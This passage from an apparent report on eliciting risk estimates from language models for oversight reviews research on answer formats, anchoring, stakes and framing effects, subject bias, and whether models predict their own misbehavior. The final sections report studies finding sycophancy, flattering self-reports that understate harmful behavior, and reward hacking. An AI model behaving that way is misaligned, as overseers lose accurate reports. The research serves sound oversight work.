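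Fewer extreme answers are an improvement only if the extreme answers were wrong. An estimate of 3% counts as extreme by this definition, but it is about right for most software updates. A format that pulls answers toward the middle could raise the estimate for a safe update above the threshold.

Jhang then tested whether asking for five weighted estimates reduces familiar biases, in five experiments on five models, one of them at two reasoning settings. In the anchoring experiment, the models estimated 50 factual quantities after seeing a number 1.5 times too high or too low. Even when told that the number came from a random generator, Qwen3-8B followed it almost completely, with an index of 0.95 on a scale where 1 means that the estimates differ by the same ratio as the anchors. Asking for five weighted estimates cut its index to 0.34 but raised that of gpt-oss-120b from 0.04 to 0.20. Claude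 Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-6.1-sol barely reacted to random anchors even without the five estimates.

The hindsight experiment used 90 everyday situations. People who know an outcome usually overestimate how predictable it was. When the prompt revealed the outcome and told the models to set it aside, gpt-6.1-sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash overcorrected slightly, giving it a lower probability than they had when predicting. Using five estimates moved Gemini's answers at its high-effort setting from 4.0 points too low to 0.5 points too high. In another condition, the prompt simply stated what had happened and asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Using five estimates there reduced Sonnet's error by 4.2 points but raised gpt-oss-120b's by 10.7. That increase was the only effect in 45 planned tests that clearly exceeded the minimum size Jhang had set in advance as worth caring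 about.

The other three experiments gave little reason to prefer the format:

- In the base-rate problems, single numbers were already almost exact. For example, if 1% of cases have a fault and a test detects 90% of faults but also flags 10% of sound cases, a flagged case has an 8.3% chance of being faulty. Five estimates raised the average error by 1.0 point for Sonnet and 0.6 for Qwen3-8B.
- The conjunction experiment compared the probability of one event with that of the same event plus a second one. The change of format had no confirmed effect.
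- In 32 everyday decisions, the prompt labelled one option as the status quo or the default and said that the label was random. Neither label had a confirmed effect in either format. Advice from an informed adviser had a large effect, as it should, but five estimates weakened it in gpt-oss-120b and both Gemini settings.

Some of the error comes from asking for weights. In Jhang's later comparison, asking for several estimates with weights, instead of without them, raised the three errors in the table by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points. When Jhang replaced the weights in those responses with equal ones, the errors changed by less than 0.1 points. The request for weights had changed the estimates themselves, so an overseer can't repair the answer by ignoring the weights.

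Weighted estimates beat a single number by 5.8 points on the two-group problems. Most of that gain came from one model, Gemma 4 26B, and leaving out a single model could turn the gain into a loss.

### Scores computed from the model's output

Some systems, including Meta's for code changes, use the probability that the model assigns to its own output instead of a number the model writes. This score can take almost any value, which avoids rounding, but it depends heavily on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) changed only the text before each answer when they measured its probability, keeping the answer, its correctness and the model's stated confidence fixed. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer.

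The order of the scores changed too. The chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one rose from 57% to 76%, compared with 70% for stated confidence. Most of the shift came from changes to the instruction. When models chose a lettered option, which is closer to Meta's choice between 0 and 1, this chance moved by only 4 points on average instead of 19. Even so, anyone who edits the prompt behind such a score should set the cut-off again.

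Stated confidence has a different weakness, which is that it can change with the wording of the answer. Kim and Kang also supplied an answer and asked the model only for the probability that it was right. Replacing one correct form of the answer with another, such as a more standard name, raised stated confidence by 11 points on average. A correct answer got only 6 points more than a plausible wrong one. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so stronger ones may do better. But an overseer who asks one model to rate another system's verdict should at least write every verdict in the same form.

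### Phrases such as "unlikely"

Sherman Kent of the CIA began the systematic study of phrases that express probability by surveying which probabilities people attached to them. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared early models with people and found that GPT-4's probabilities differed from human ones for 12 of 17 phrases.

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 newer models to turn 11 probability phrases into numbers and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people did, but gave most of them higher numbers. The gap was largest for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at 37%. The upward bias was about 2.1 points larger for the negative phrases "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely"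 and "probable", but this difference was only borderline significant, and it was not significant when the models also explained their answers. If a model calls a risk of data loss "unlikely", a human reader may picture a smaller risk than the model would attach to the word.

Petridis and colleagues also had each model choose a phrase for a number and then, in a separate query, turn the phrase back into a number. GPT-5.5 did best, with an average error of 4.5 points, which is still large enough to move a 3% risk across the threshold. Four models, three of them small open ones, had average errors above 25 points, the error they would have had by always answering 50.

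An overseer might instead have the model put an existing probability into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of 100 simulated probability estimates and asked for one phrase per set, chosen from seven that ran from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The estimates concerned floods, cancer, severe drug allergy, gambling, restaurants or sightings of the northern lights. The study scored each model from 0 to 1 on whether it used stronger phrases for higher probabilities and used the whole list. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, and its score changed little between subjects. Most of the smaller models scored much lower, and the subject affected their scores, but not in any consistent direction. High stakes had no systematic effect either. An overseer therefore can't correct for the subject with a rule such as reading every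 flood warning as one step too strong.

A model loses information when it states a risk as a phrase instead of a number, even if it chooses the phrase perfectly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's guidance defines "very unlikely" as 0% to 10%, so the phrase describes both the update with a 3% risk, which should go ahead, and the update with an 8% risk, which should wait.

### Ranges and scores from 1 to 5

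A range shows the overseer how uncertain the model's estimate is, but it may not be enough to make the decision. Suppose the model gives a range of 1% to 10%. If both ends are equally likely to be right, the average risk is 5.5% and the update should wait. If the lower end has an 80% chance of being right, the average is 2.8% and the update should go ahead. The expected loss depends on that average, which the overseer can't calculate from the range alone. A wide range is still a reason to investigate further before deciding.

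Models probably cannot judge such ranges well. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also asked models for a phrase describing how certain the supplied estimates were, and none scored above 0.40. Using a different measure of spread raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.37 to 0.57. Models mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", however widely the estimates varied. Some evidence suggests that the spread of a model's own estimates is informative. In the hearsay study, Jhang found that five estimates from a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model moved 13% closer together after new evidence stated as fact, and 8% further apart after hearsay. People become less overconfident when they assign a probability to every interval on a scale, but neither of Jhang's studies tested that method on models.

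A score from 1 to 5 is a rounded estimate of risk. Dai and Wang compared five scales and found that a scale from 0 to 5 was the worst for every model. An overseer can't compare a 1 to 5 score with a 5% threshold without defining each score as a band of probabilities, with 5% as one of the boundaries. Many changes will also get the same score. If a gate should stop the riskiest 100 of 1,000 changes and 300 of them score 4, the overseer can't use the score to choose among those 300.

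### Thresholds and rankings

For a threshold decision, the best-supported form is a single percentage, with decimals allowed, given after a short written calculation if the prompt contains the figures for one. Five weighted estimates are harder to justify, because they can make the system respond less to evidence and can raise low probabilities that were correct. If people also want a phrase, the system can add one from a fixed table after making the decision.

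For ranking, the form of the answer should produce few ties. A score computed from the model's output works well if the overseer has access to it and uses the same prompt for every case. Otherwise, a stated percentage is the natural choice. A scale from 0 to 20 may rank better when risks are spread widely, but if most updates have a risk between 1% and 5%, nearly all of them will score 0 or 1.

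## Keeping stakes and irrelevant details out of the estimate

The careful version of the question about the file-management update contains an event, a base rate and some evidence, but real requests usually contain more. An engineer might add that the files belong to a hospital, that the head of support is nervous about this release, or that everyone hopes to ship on Friday. These remarks don't change the chance of data loss unless they hint at a fact about the system, but they are all in the prompt when the model estimates that chance.

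Such remarks could plausibly affect the estimate. People tend to write cautiously about grave consequences, and a model trained on that writing may do the same. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward telling people what they want to hear.

### What double counting costs

If the stakes move the estimate as well as the threshold, the overseer is in effect using a different threshold from the one the company chose. Suppose that mentioning the hospital adds 1.03 to the log-odds of every estimate, as much as the change of wording did in the running example. Comparing these raised estimates with 5% leads to the same decisions as comparing the original estimates with a lower threshold, whose log-odds are

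ln(0.05/0.95) − 1.03 = −3.97

or a probability of about 1.8%. That threshold would be right if a missed incident were 53 times as bad as a needless hold, but the company had settled on 19 times. An update with a true risk of 3% now waits, at an expected cost of 9.7 instead of 5.7.

A remark that lowers the estimates is also harmful. If mentioning the hope of shipping on Friday lowers the log-odds by 1.03, the effective threshold rises to about 13%, so a missed incident counts as less than 7 times as bad as a needless hold. An update with an 8% risk then goes out, with an expected loss of 15.2 instead of the 9.2 from holding it. The company's written policy still gives the threshold as 5%, so nobody reading it would notice the change.

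### Small models' estimates with and without payoffs

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* tests this problem most directly. The researchers turned records from 20 public datasets into short written cases, ten from each dataset, on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions and machine failures. One case describes a 27-year-old student who has no scholarship and has passed none of nine courses, and the model has to estimate the probability that the student drops out. For each case, the model first estimated the probability five times from the evidence alone, and the researchers averaged the answers. In a new session, it received the same evidence along with the payoffs, and gave a probability and a decision together. In the student's case, the penalty was 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for a missed dropout.

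Each of the 200 cases came with five pairs of costs, which implied decision thresholds of 9.1%, 16.7%, 50%, 83.3% and 90.9%. Each pair appeared in eight framings:

- paying for an intervention, or buying insurance
- placing a bet, or buying a contract from a trading desk
- choosing between a flat fee and payment only on success, or between selling an asset now and holding out for more
- weighing the relative costs of two mistakes, or the relative rewards of two correct decisions

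With two repeats of each prompt, this made 16,000 decision prompts for every style of prompting.

The study's measure of instability is belief distortion error, the average absolute difference between the probability given with payoffs and the averaged probability given without them. This would be above zero even if payoffs had no effect, because the models' answers vary from run to run. The researchers therefore ran prompts again to measure that variation. If s₁ is the standard deviation of a single estimate given with payoffs, and s₂ that of a single estimate given without them, repeat variation alone should produce an error of about

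floor = √(2/π) × √(s₁² + s₂²/5)

The 5 is there because the estimate without payoffs is an average of five. The part of the error above the floor is then

excess = √(error² − floor²)

or zero if the error is below the floor. For example, if s₁ is 6 percentage points and s₂ is 5, the floor is 5.1 points. A measured error of 13 points leaves an excess of 12.0. Simply subtracting the floor would give 7.9, which is too low, because independent sources of variation add as squares. The formula assumes normally distributed noise, although about half of the repeated short answers were identical, and the researchers call the floor a reference rather than a correction.

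Payoffs changed the estimates substantially. The excess was 16 to 24 points when the models answered directly, and 10 to 27 points when they reasoned first, with or without worked examples. All six were small open models with at most 12 billion parameters.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model to repeat its own earlier probability and choose the action with the lower expected cost. In models trained to answer directly, the excess fell to between 2 and 12 points. It rose by at most 2 points in framings left out of training, but doubled or tripled on new subjects. An overseer who fine-tunes a model on loan applications therefore can't assume that its estimates for software updates will be as stable. Training to reason first reduced the excess in the four smaller models, but the two largest did about as well with a prompt alone.

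These results show that the estimates were unstable, but not that high stakes raised them. The measure leaves out the direction of each change, and it compares prompts that have payoffs with prompts that have none, rather than large losses with small ones. The second prompt also asked for a decision, which may have contributed to the shift. It is also unclear whether a 3% estimate would rise by 16 points, to 19%, because estimates that low may move much less than the average.

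### Larger models

In larger models, abstract payoffs seem to affect stated probabilities much less. In their tests on medical diagnosis, Yamin and colleagues also asked for each probability with a note that the answer would be scored by its squared error, which rewards honest estimates. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, answers with and without the note differed by about as much as repeated runs did. For Llama-4 Scout, they differed by substantially more. This is a mild test, though, because a scoring rule doesn't describe harm to anyone.

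In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the stakes much more. They let ten models answer or decline difficult questions, with one point for a right answer, none for declining and a penalty of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models' stated confidence stayed about the same at every penalty. An overseer should want this in an estimate, although Wang and colleagues describe it as a lack of cost-awareness. The models failed in their decisions about when to answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident, but the models still answered almost every question.

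Other experiments compare the estimates a model states with how it acts. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for the probability of future events, then had them bet on those events at prediction-market odds. Each model bet on the side its own estimate favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side. GPT-4o and two Gemini 2.5 models had bet perfectly on a coin toss, so they could do the arithmetic. A model could reasonably treat the market odds as evidence and move its estimate toward them, but moving part of the way would make the bet smaller rather than reverse it.

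The bets don't show that the payoffs changed the models' estimates, because Pal and colleagues didn't ask for a second probability while the models were betting. A model might have kept its estimate but ignored it when betting. The models are also old. Smolin and Wilder tested newer ones and found that weaker models often needed a higher probability to act on a bet than on an equivalent instruction, though such differences had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

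Stated confidence may still reflect things other than likelihood. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models without built-in reasoning answer a question, report their confidence, and then decide whether to give the answer to a user. Their confidence was more closely related to that decision than to whether the answer was right. If the same is true of risk estimates, a consideration relevant only to the decision could also influence the estimate.

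Wang and Kumaran both studied models' confidence in their own answers. An overseer needs to know whether a model gives a higher probability of data loss when the files belong to a hospital, but few tests have measured this kind of effect directly. Until there are more, the results for larger models are a reason to expect a smaller effect than in small models, but they don't justify keeping the mention of the hospital in the prompt.

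### Audiences and hoped-for answers

A prompt can also indicate what answer would be welcome. In a small informal experiment in 2025, GPT-4o estimated the probability that AI alignment would be solved before 2040. The prompt named either a researcher or a policymaker as the audience, and two of the four versions added that the model was trying to reassure that person. Each version ran eight times in separate conversations. Asking for reassurance raised the estimate by nearly 30% (probably percentage points) for both audiences, while the choice of audience made little difference.

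An effect that large would matter a great deal, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. It used one question, which has no known answer, and one model, which is now old. The write-up doesn't report how much the eight answers varied. The prompt also told the model to reassure someone. That is an instruction about the answer's purpose, and it is much stronger than a passing mention that the reader is worried. The experiment does suggest that an overseer shouldn't ask for an estimate and a reassuring message in the same prompt.

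Asking again in the same conversation also changed the estimate, which drifted down in the versions with reassurance and up in the others. A repeated question can suggest that the first answer was unsatisfactory, so someone who keeps asking until the estimate looks right may be causing the change.

Pal and colleagues tested a more direct form of pressure. After a model answered a question, they replied with a challenge such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect" and recorded whether it changed its answer. A model should change its answer more often when its confidence is low. The models did so only moderately, and sometimes changed high-confidence answers or kept low-confidence ones. Changes of answer tracked confidence most closely in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and no more closely in the two Gemini models than in much smaller open ones. The experiment measured changes of answer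 rather than changes of probability, but the same pressure arises when an engineer objects that 8% "seems high". The first estimate should stand unless the engineer gives a reason, which should then be included in the evidence for a new estimate.

### Risk attitude and probability

Two models can agree that an update has a 3% chance of losing data and still disagree about releasing it. One might minimize expected loss, while the other accepts a worse average result to avoid the chance of a large loss. A model that holds back every update with a risk above 2% acts as if a missed incident were 49 times as bad as a needless hold.

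Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, measured models' attitudes to risk using gambles with odds stated in the prompt. In the basic version, a model chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a certain payment of 5 to 15 tokens. The payment at which it switched is its certainty equivalent, and a lower one means the model is more risk-averse. GPT-4.1 switched at about 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral on this scale of whole tokens.

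Newer models were also more stable. The researchers rewrote the prompt in 37 ways and added 31 sentences that shouldn't matter, such as a note that a financial adviser would review the answer. Excluding the most variable fifth of the results, the added sentences moved the switching point by less than 0.01 tokens in GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5 was the only leading model whose switching point moved more, by about 0.9 tokens.

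Larger stakes still changed the models' choices. The researchers raised the gamble's expected value from $10 to $10 million while keeping the odds at 50%. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would accept a guaranteed payment about 5% below the expected value at $10, and about 15% below it at $10 million. The discount grew from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5, and from nothing to about 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some models were also more careful with other people's winnings. Opus 5 switched to the guaranteed payment at 9.1 tokens when playing for itself and at 8.0 when playing for a human, while GPT-5.6 Sol switched at the same point for both.

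These results don't show that newer models state more stable probabilities, because the models never had to estimate one. The stability may not carry over to estimates. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are stable because they calculate the expected value and act on it, and a calculation gives the same result however the question is worded. When the models made the choice with the higher expected value, GPT-4o's reasoning ignored the scenario 35% of the time and GPT-5.6's did so 93% of the time. A question about a software update often offers no such calculation, so the model has to judge which details of the scenario matter. The results are more encouraging for questions that supply a base rate and the frequencies needed for Bayes' rule. However, all the gambles had even odds, so they don't show how models treat a 3% chance of a large loss.

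A model that gives a verdict has to weigh false alarms against missed problems, even when nobody has specified how bad each mistake would be. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues studied this in emergency medicine in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026). They asked models for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. From the two answers, they inferred how much more weight each model gave to a missed emergency than to an unnecessary referral. Across 1,248 case variations, the inferred ratio varied substantially between models and even between reasoning settings of the same model.

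These unstated priorities may explain an earlier result, in which the consumer service ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care for only 48% of patients who clearly needed it and wrongly recommended it for about 10% of the others. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, and found that its probabilities ranked the patients well. When they told it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. They couldn't reproduce the service, and even at the same rate of false alarms, the service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed. Unstated priorities therefore seem to explain much of the failure, but not all of it.

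Small models may not notice that the costs are missing. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* tested this by replacing one or both costs with irrelevant sentences of similar length, such as "Taking the FLAT FEE requires 3 hours of paperwork." When answering directly, the models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Fine-tuning raised this to at least 85%.

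### Applying the costs outside the model

The safest method is to ask for the probability in a new session that doesn't mention the stakes, then use ordinary software to compare the answer with the threshold. An overseer could instead state in the prompt how bad each kind of mistake would be and let the model decide, but models vary in how well they follow such instructions. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout all struggled to adopt the weights they were given for different mistakes, or to describe the weights their decisions implied. In the emergency study, the newer GPT-5.4 followed the stated weights closely, even with minimal reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially when told that one mistake was 100 times as bad as the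 other.

How much the overseer gains by moving the costs outside the model depends on where the model goes wrong. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided the loss from bad decisions into two parts. The first is the extra expected loss from acting on the model's stated probability instead of the correct one. The second is the further loss, or occasionally gain, when the model's decision differs from the one its stated probability implies. Software that applies the threshold to the stated probability removes only the second part. On artificial problems with known answers, GPT-5.5 without reasoning lost a lot in the second way, even when the problems were easy. When the prompt supplied the probability, it still chose the action with the lower expected cost only 87% to 90% of the time. With medium reasoning it chose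 reliably, and the remaining loss on the harder problems came mainly from wrong probabilities.

Wang and colleagues found the same limit. They tested models on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge. For wrong-answer penalties of 10 or more, they replaced each model's choice to answer or decline with a rule based on its stated confidence. All ten models scored better. GPT-5-mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But every model still scored below the zero it would get by never answering, because the models were too confident in wrong answers.

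Sun and colleagues also found that training a model to make better decisions could improve its actions without improving its stated probabilities. A model's record of good decisions is therefore not enough to justify applying a separate threshold to its estimates.

To keep the stakes out of the estimate, the overseer has to decide where each sentence of a draft prompt belongs. The table shows these decisions for the update.

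| Sentence in the draft | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| "The files belong to a hospital, so losing them would be a disaster." | Put the cost into the threshold. |
| "The hospital's files are on a storage system that has failed twice this year." | Keep the failures, which are evidence, and leave out the hospital. |
| "The head of support is nervous about this release." | Find out why. Include anything she has observed. |
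| "We hope to ship on Friday." | Delete it. |
| "Should we release it?" | Ask for the probability of the event instead. |

Some severity will remain because the definition of the event needs the phrase "permanently unrecoverable", which sounds serious. If every update uses the same definition, the phrase at least can't make one update look riskier than another.

The estimate should be requested in a new session because earlier text can affect it even when the facts are the same. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several different pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning that preceded them. An estimate requested after a long discussion about deadlines and angry customers may therefore depend partly on that discussion. The same applies when an agent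 has spent an hour trying to finish a task and then rates the risk of its next step. It is better to get that estimate from a separate model that receives only the proposed action and the relevant facts.

A model's decision can reflect information that its stated probability leaves out, as in the diagnosis tests by Yamin and colleagues, so separating the estimate from the decision can lose that information. An overseer can recover some of it by asking the model for a verdict in another session, with the stakes stated, and sending the case to a person when the verdict differs from the decision the threshold gives. The overseer shouldn't change the probability to fit the verdict, which may reflect the model's attitude to risk.

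## Asking about different subjects, including the model itself

The company with the file-management agent may also run an agent that sends invoices, and the same model may estimate the risk of updates to both. If it estimates 5% for the file agent and 2% for the invoicing agent, the overseer can't tell whether the subject influenced the model, because the two kinds of update may differ in risk.

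### Comparing errors instead of estimates

To isolate a subject effect, the overseer needs a known base rate for each subject. The model's error in one subject is

error = log-odds of the estimate − log-odds of the base rate

and the subject effect is the difference between the errors in two subjects. Suppose that 3% of past updates to the file agent lost data, and 0.5% of past updates to the invoicing agent did. The overseer withholds these rates and asks about a typical update of each kind.

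| | File agent | Invoicing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 3% | 0.5% |
| Model's estimate | 5% | 2% |
| Error in percentage points | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Error in log-odds | 0.53 | 1.40 |

The subject effect is 1.40 − 0.53 = 0.87. The model overstates the odds of data loss for both agents, but by a factor 2.4 times as large for the invoicing agent. In percentage points, the error would have looked larger for the file agent.

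The method needs a lot of past cases. If the base rates came from 3 losses in 100 updates and 1 loss in 200, the standard error of the difference would be about

√(1/3 + 1/97 + 1/1 + 1/199) = 1.16

which is larger than the effect itself. With 50 recorded losses for each agent, it would fall to about 0.2. Most companies won't have that many, but they could test the model on public statistics instead. *OpenEstimate* (2025), a benchmark of 178 real-world statistics in three domains, is one example of such a question bank.

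Even a clear difference could arise either because the model doesn't know how rarely invoicing updates lose data or because the subject sways it even when it has the right figures. Giving the same base rate and evidence for both agents rules out the first explanation. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues used this design in their test of verbal labels. When the prompt also stated the key summary figures outright, the quality of the labels varied less between subjects but didn't improve overall. An overseer who supplies the base rate may also see less variation between subjects.

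### Errors on questions with known answers

How far risk estimates are too high or too low differs between tasks. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) compared risk scores from four models with known outcomes in 31 datasets on subjects such as finance, medicine and transport. In many datasets the scores were consistently too high or consistently too low, even where the models ranked the cases well. Applying the same correction to all subjects would therefore make some estimates worse.

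A correction for each subject may still be too broad. Ren and colleagues also had the models predict other columns of the same datasets. Only 19% of the variation in how well GPT-4o mini ranked cases was between datasets, and the rest was between questions about the same dataset. The between-dataset share rose to 53% after they adjusted for how predictable each outcome was. These figures concern ranking rather than level, and the models are old. The results still suggest that an overseer should check the model on the exact question it will answer, such as whether an update loses data, and not just on software in general.

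Comparing forecasting scores across subjects is also misleading. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Always forecasting the base rate b gives an average score of b × (1 − b). That is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and 0.029 for events that happen 3% of the time, so a model can look far better at forecasting data loss than sports without any skill at either.

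Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, scored six models on 3,000 resolved questions in nine categories from the prediction market Polymarket. For events after the models' training data ended, each model's scores differed more between categories than the Claude versions' scores differed from one another. But no category was easy for every model. On the same 34 geopolitics questions, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and the later Opus 4.6 scored 0.229. With so few questions, some of that gap may be chance.

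Risk estimates may vary by subject partly because people write about what is unusual. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) gives this "reporting bias" as one reason older models had trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones. An update that exposes customers' invoices gets an incident report and perhaps a news story, but nobody writes about the thousands of updates that go smoothly. Models might therefore overestimate risk most in subjects where failures attract attention, though this is a guess about how the bias affects numerical estimates.

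### Framing in military and civilian scenarios

The subject can also change how much the wording matters. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) compared gain and loss wording in seven scenarios. Three were civilian (a business merger, a career change and a championship game) and four were geopolitical (a maritime crisis, a trade route dispute, and a border dispute in both English and French). In each, five models chose between a safe option, a moderate risk and a high risk, all with the same expected value. In one version, the options were a certain gain of 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point and a 25% chance of 2 points. Payne scored the choices 0, 1 and 2, and measured how much the average score rose when the wording changed from gains to losses.

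Payne concludes that military scenarios produce far larger framing effects than civilian ones, but a plain average of Payne's figures is higher for the civilian scenarios (0.38) than for the geopolitical ones (0.22). The English border dispute shifted choices more than the merger did, by 0.24 to 0.64 points compared with −0.24 to 0.12. The championship game had the largest effect, at 1.40 to 1.84 points, and in the career scenario the effect reversed in all five models.

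The championship result is also hard to interpret. The score was level in the gain version, but in the loss version the team was 15 points behind with two minutes left, which gives a coach good reason to gamble regardless of the wording.

Payne's results show that the size and even the direction of a framing effect can change with the scenario. An overseer who measures the effect of loss wording on questions about software and subtracts it from estimates about military systems could therefore make those estimates worse. The results can't show that models overestimate military risks, because Payne measured choices and the prompts supplied every probability.

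### Estimates of existential risk

Some risks, such as human extinction, have no base rate, so nobody can calculate the error in a model's estimate. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Kauk took the question word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

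| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 4.6 | 23.0 |

Each model's figure is the average of five runs, which narrows the spread somewhat but can't account for a fivefold difference from the researchers.

The models' agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 experts who had studied the question separately would be, because the models learned from much of the same text. That text probably included the survey and its published results. The models referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Developers also train models in similar ways to give measured answers on controversial subjects. Kauk concludes that the 10% is unlikely to be an independent judgment and plausibly reflects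 an average of what people have written, shaped by that training.

Shared errors greatly reduce what an overseer gains by consulting more models. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, averaging n models is worth only as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 241 models are worth about two. Nobody can measure that correlation for extinction, but Li and colleagues found that models tend to miss the same forecasts. For events after the models' training data ended, the average correlation between their squared errors was 0.62.

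Some of the variation between models is systematic. The typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, and newer models agreed more closely than older ones. Kauk notes that this would fit a growing understanding of what AI systems can do, but newer models may also share more training data. Researchers could test this by training a model on data without any published estimates and seeing whether it still answers about 10%.

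The narrow range also doesn't show that the estimate is robust to wording. Kauk used one English prompt, so the range measures disagreement between models on that prompt. If another wording changed every model's estimate from 10% to 4%, the range would be just as narrow.

Kauk also asked the models for the most likely cause, and described four candidates in detail, including engineered pathogens, automated warfare and AI systems that seek power. These came from a separate overview of AI risks, not from the survey question. Listing the ways an event could happen often raises people's estimates of how likely it is, so the list may have raised the models' estimates too. To test this, someone would have to ask the question with and without the list, ideally in several wordings and languages.

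### What models' answers about themselves predict

An overseer may ask a model how likely it is to misbehave. Because the question is about the model itself, the model might have information that nobody else has. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether it does, using nine behavioral evaluations and twelve model entries. Six entries were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

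One evaluation measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A model answered multiple-choice questions, and a simulated user then insisted that a different option was correct. Blandfort and Pawar counted how often the model gave up a correct answer in each of 23 academic subjects and compared those rates with the model's own predictions. Other evaluations covered lying under pressure, breaking a company's policy, misusing tools and blackmail.

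They scored the predictions by correlation, which is 1 if the predicted rates rise and fall exactly with the measured ones and 0 if the two are unrelated. A model that gave the same prediction every time scored 0. The table shows the average correlation for each way of asking.

| What the prompt contained | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
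|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

A model's answers about itself were almost useless when it saw only a description. They improved when it saw the exact items, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" worked at least as well, so the useful part of the answer was about AI agents and not about that particular model. In their free-text reasoning, models typically answered questions about themselves with a statement of policy, such as "I would not", and then predicted exactly 0%.

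Several controls support that reading:

- If a model were reporting on itself, its predictions should fit its own behavior better than other models' behavior. With the exact items, they correlated at 0.27 with its own and 0.25 with the others'.
- When Blandfort and Pawar gave a model its own measured results from other test conditions, its predictions reached 0.19. A separate model with the same record reached 0.28.
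- A model that reads "you" throughout a description might imagine itself and then report the result as typical. The researchers therefore rewrote the surrounding text in the third person and repeated the test on the six smaller models. Questions about the model itself scored 0.37 and questions about AI agents in general scored 0.38.
- They estimated how well a perfect predictor could do given the noise in each measurement, and left out cases where the behavior was too noisy or too constant to predict.

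Larger models didn't clearly do better, though the uncertainty was too wide to rule out a small improvement. Other research also finds that models describe themselves poorly. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), human raters saw stable differences in how guarded the models were, but the models' ratings of their own guardedness correlated at −0.14 with the human ratings.

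Asking about "you" did change how high the predictions were. On the six evaluations where a high rate meant harmful behavior, models working from a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower when the question was about the model itself. When they saw the exact items, the gap was 9 points. On a knowledge test, where a high rate is good, asking about "you" raised the predictions, so the models weren't simply giving lower numbers about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than their main findings.

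The paper warns against treating the generic question as the self-question with the flattery removed. Answers to the two questions predicted behavior about equally well but ranked the situations differently. With the exact items, the two sets of predictions correlated at only 0.43 across conditions, so adding 15 points to a model's answer about itself would not reproduce its answer about agents in general.

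Asking the generic question reduces the flattering bias, but the answers are not always closer to the truth. When the prompt contained only a description, generic answers understated the measured rates by 7 points on average, compared with 19 for self-reports. But their typical error, ignoring direction, was 27 points, compared with 25 for self-reports. In the evaluation of reward hacking, where models could score extra points by picking an answer they believed was wrong, self-reports were 2 points too low and generic answers were 31 points too high.

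### Evidence that models know something about themselves

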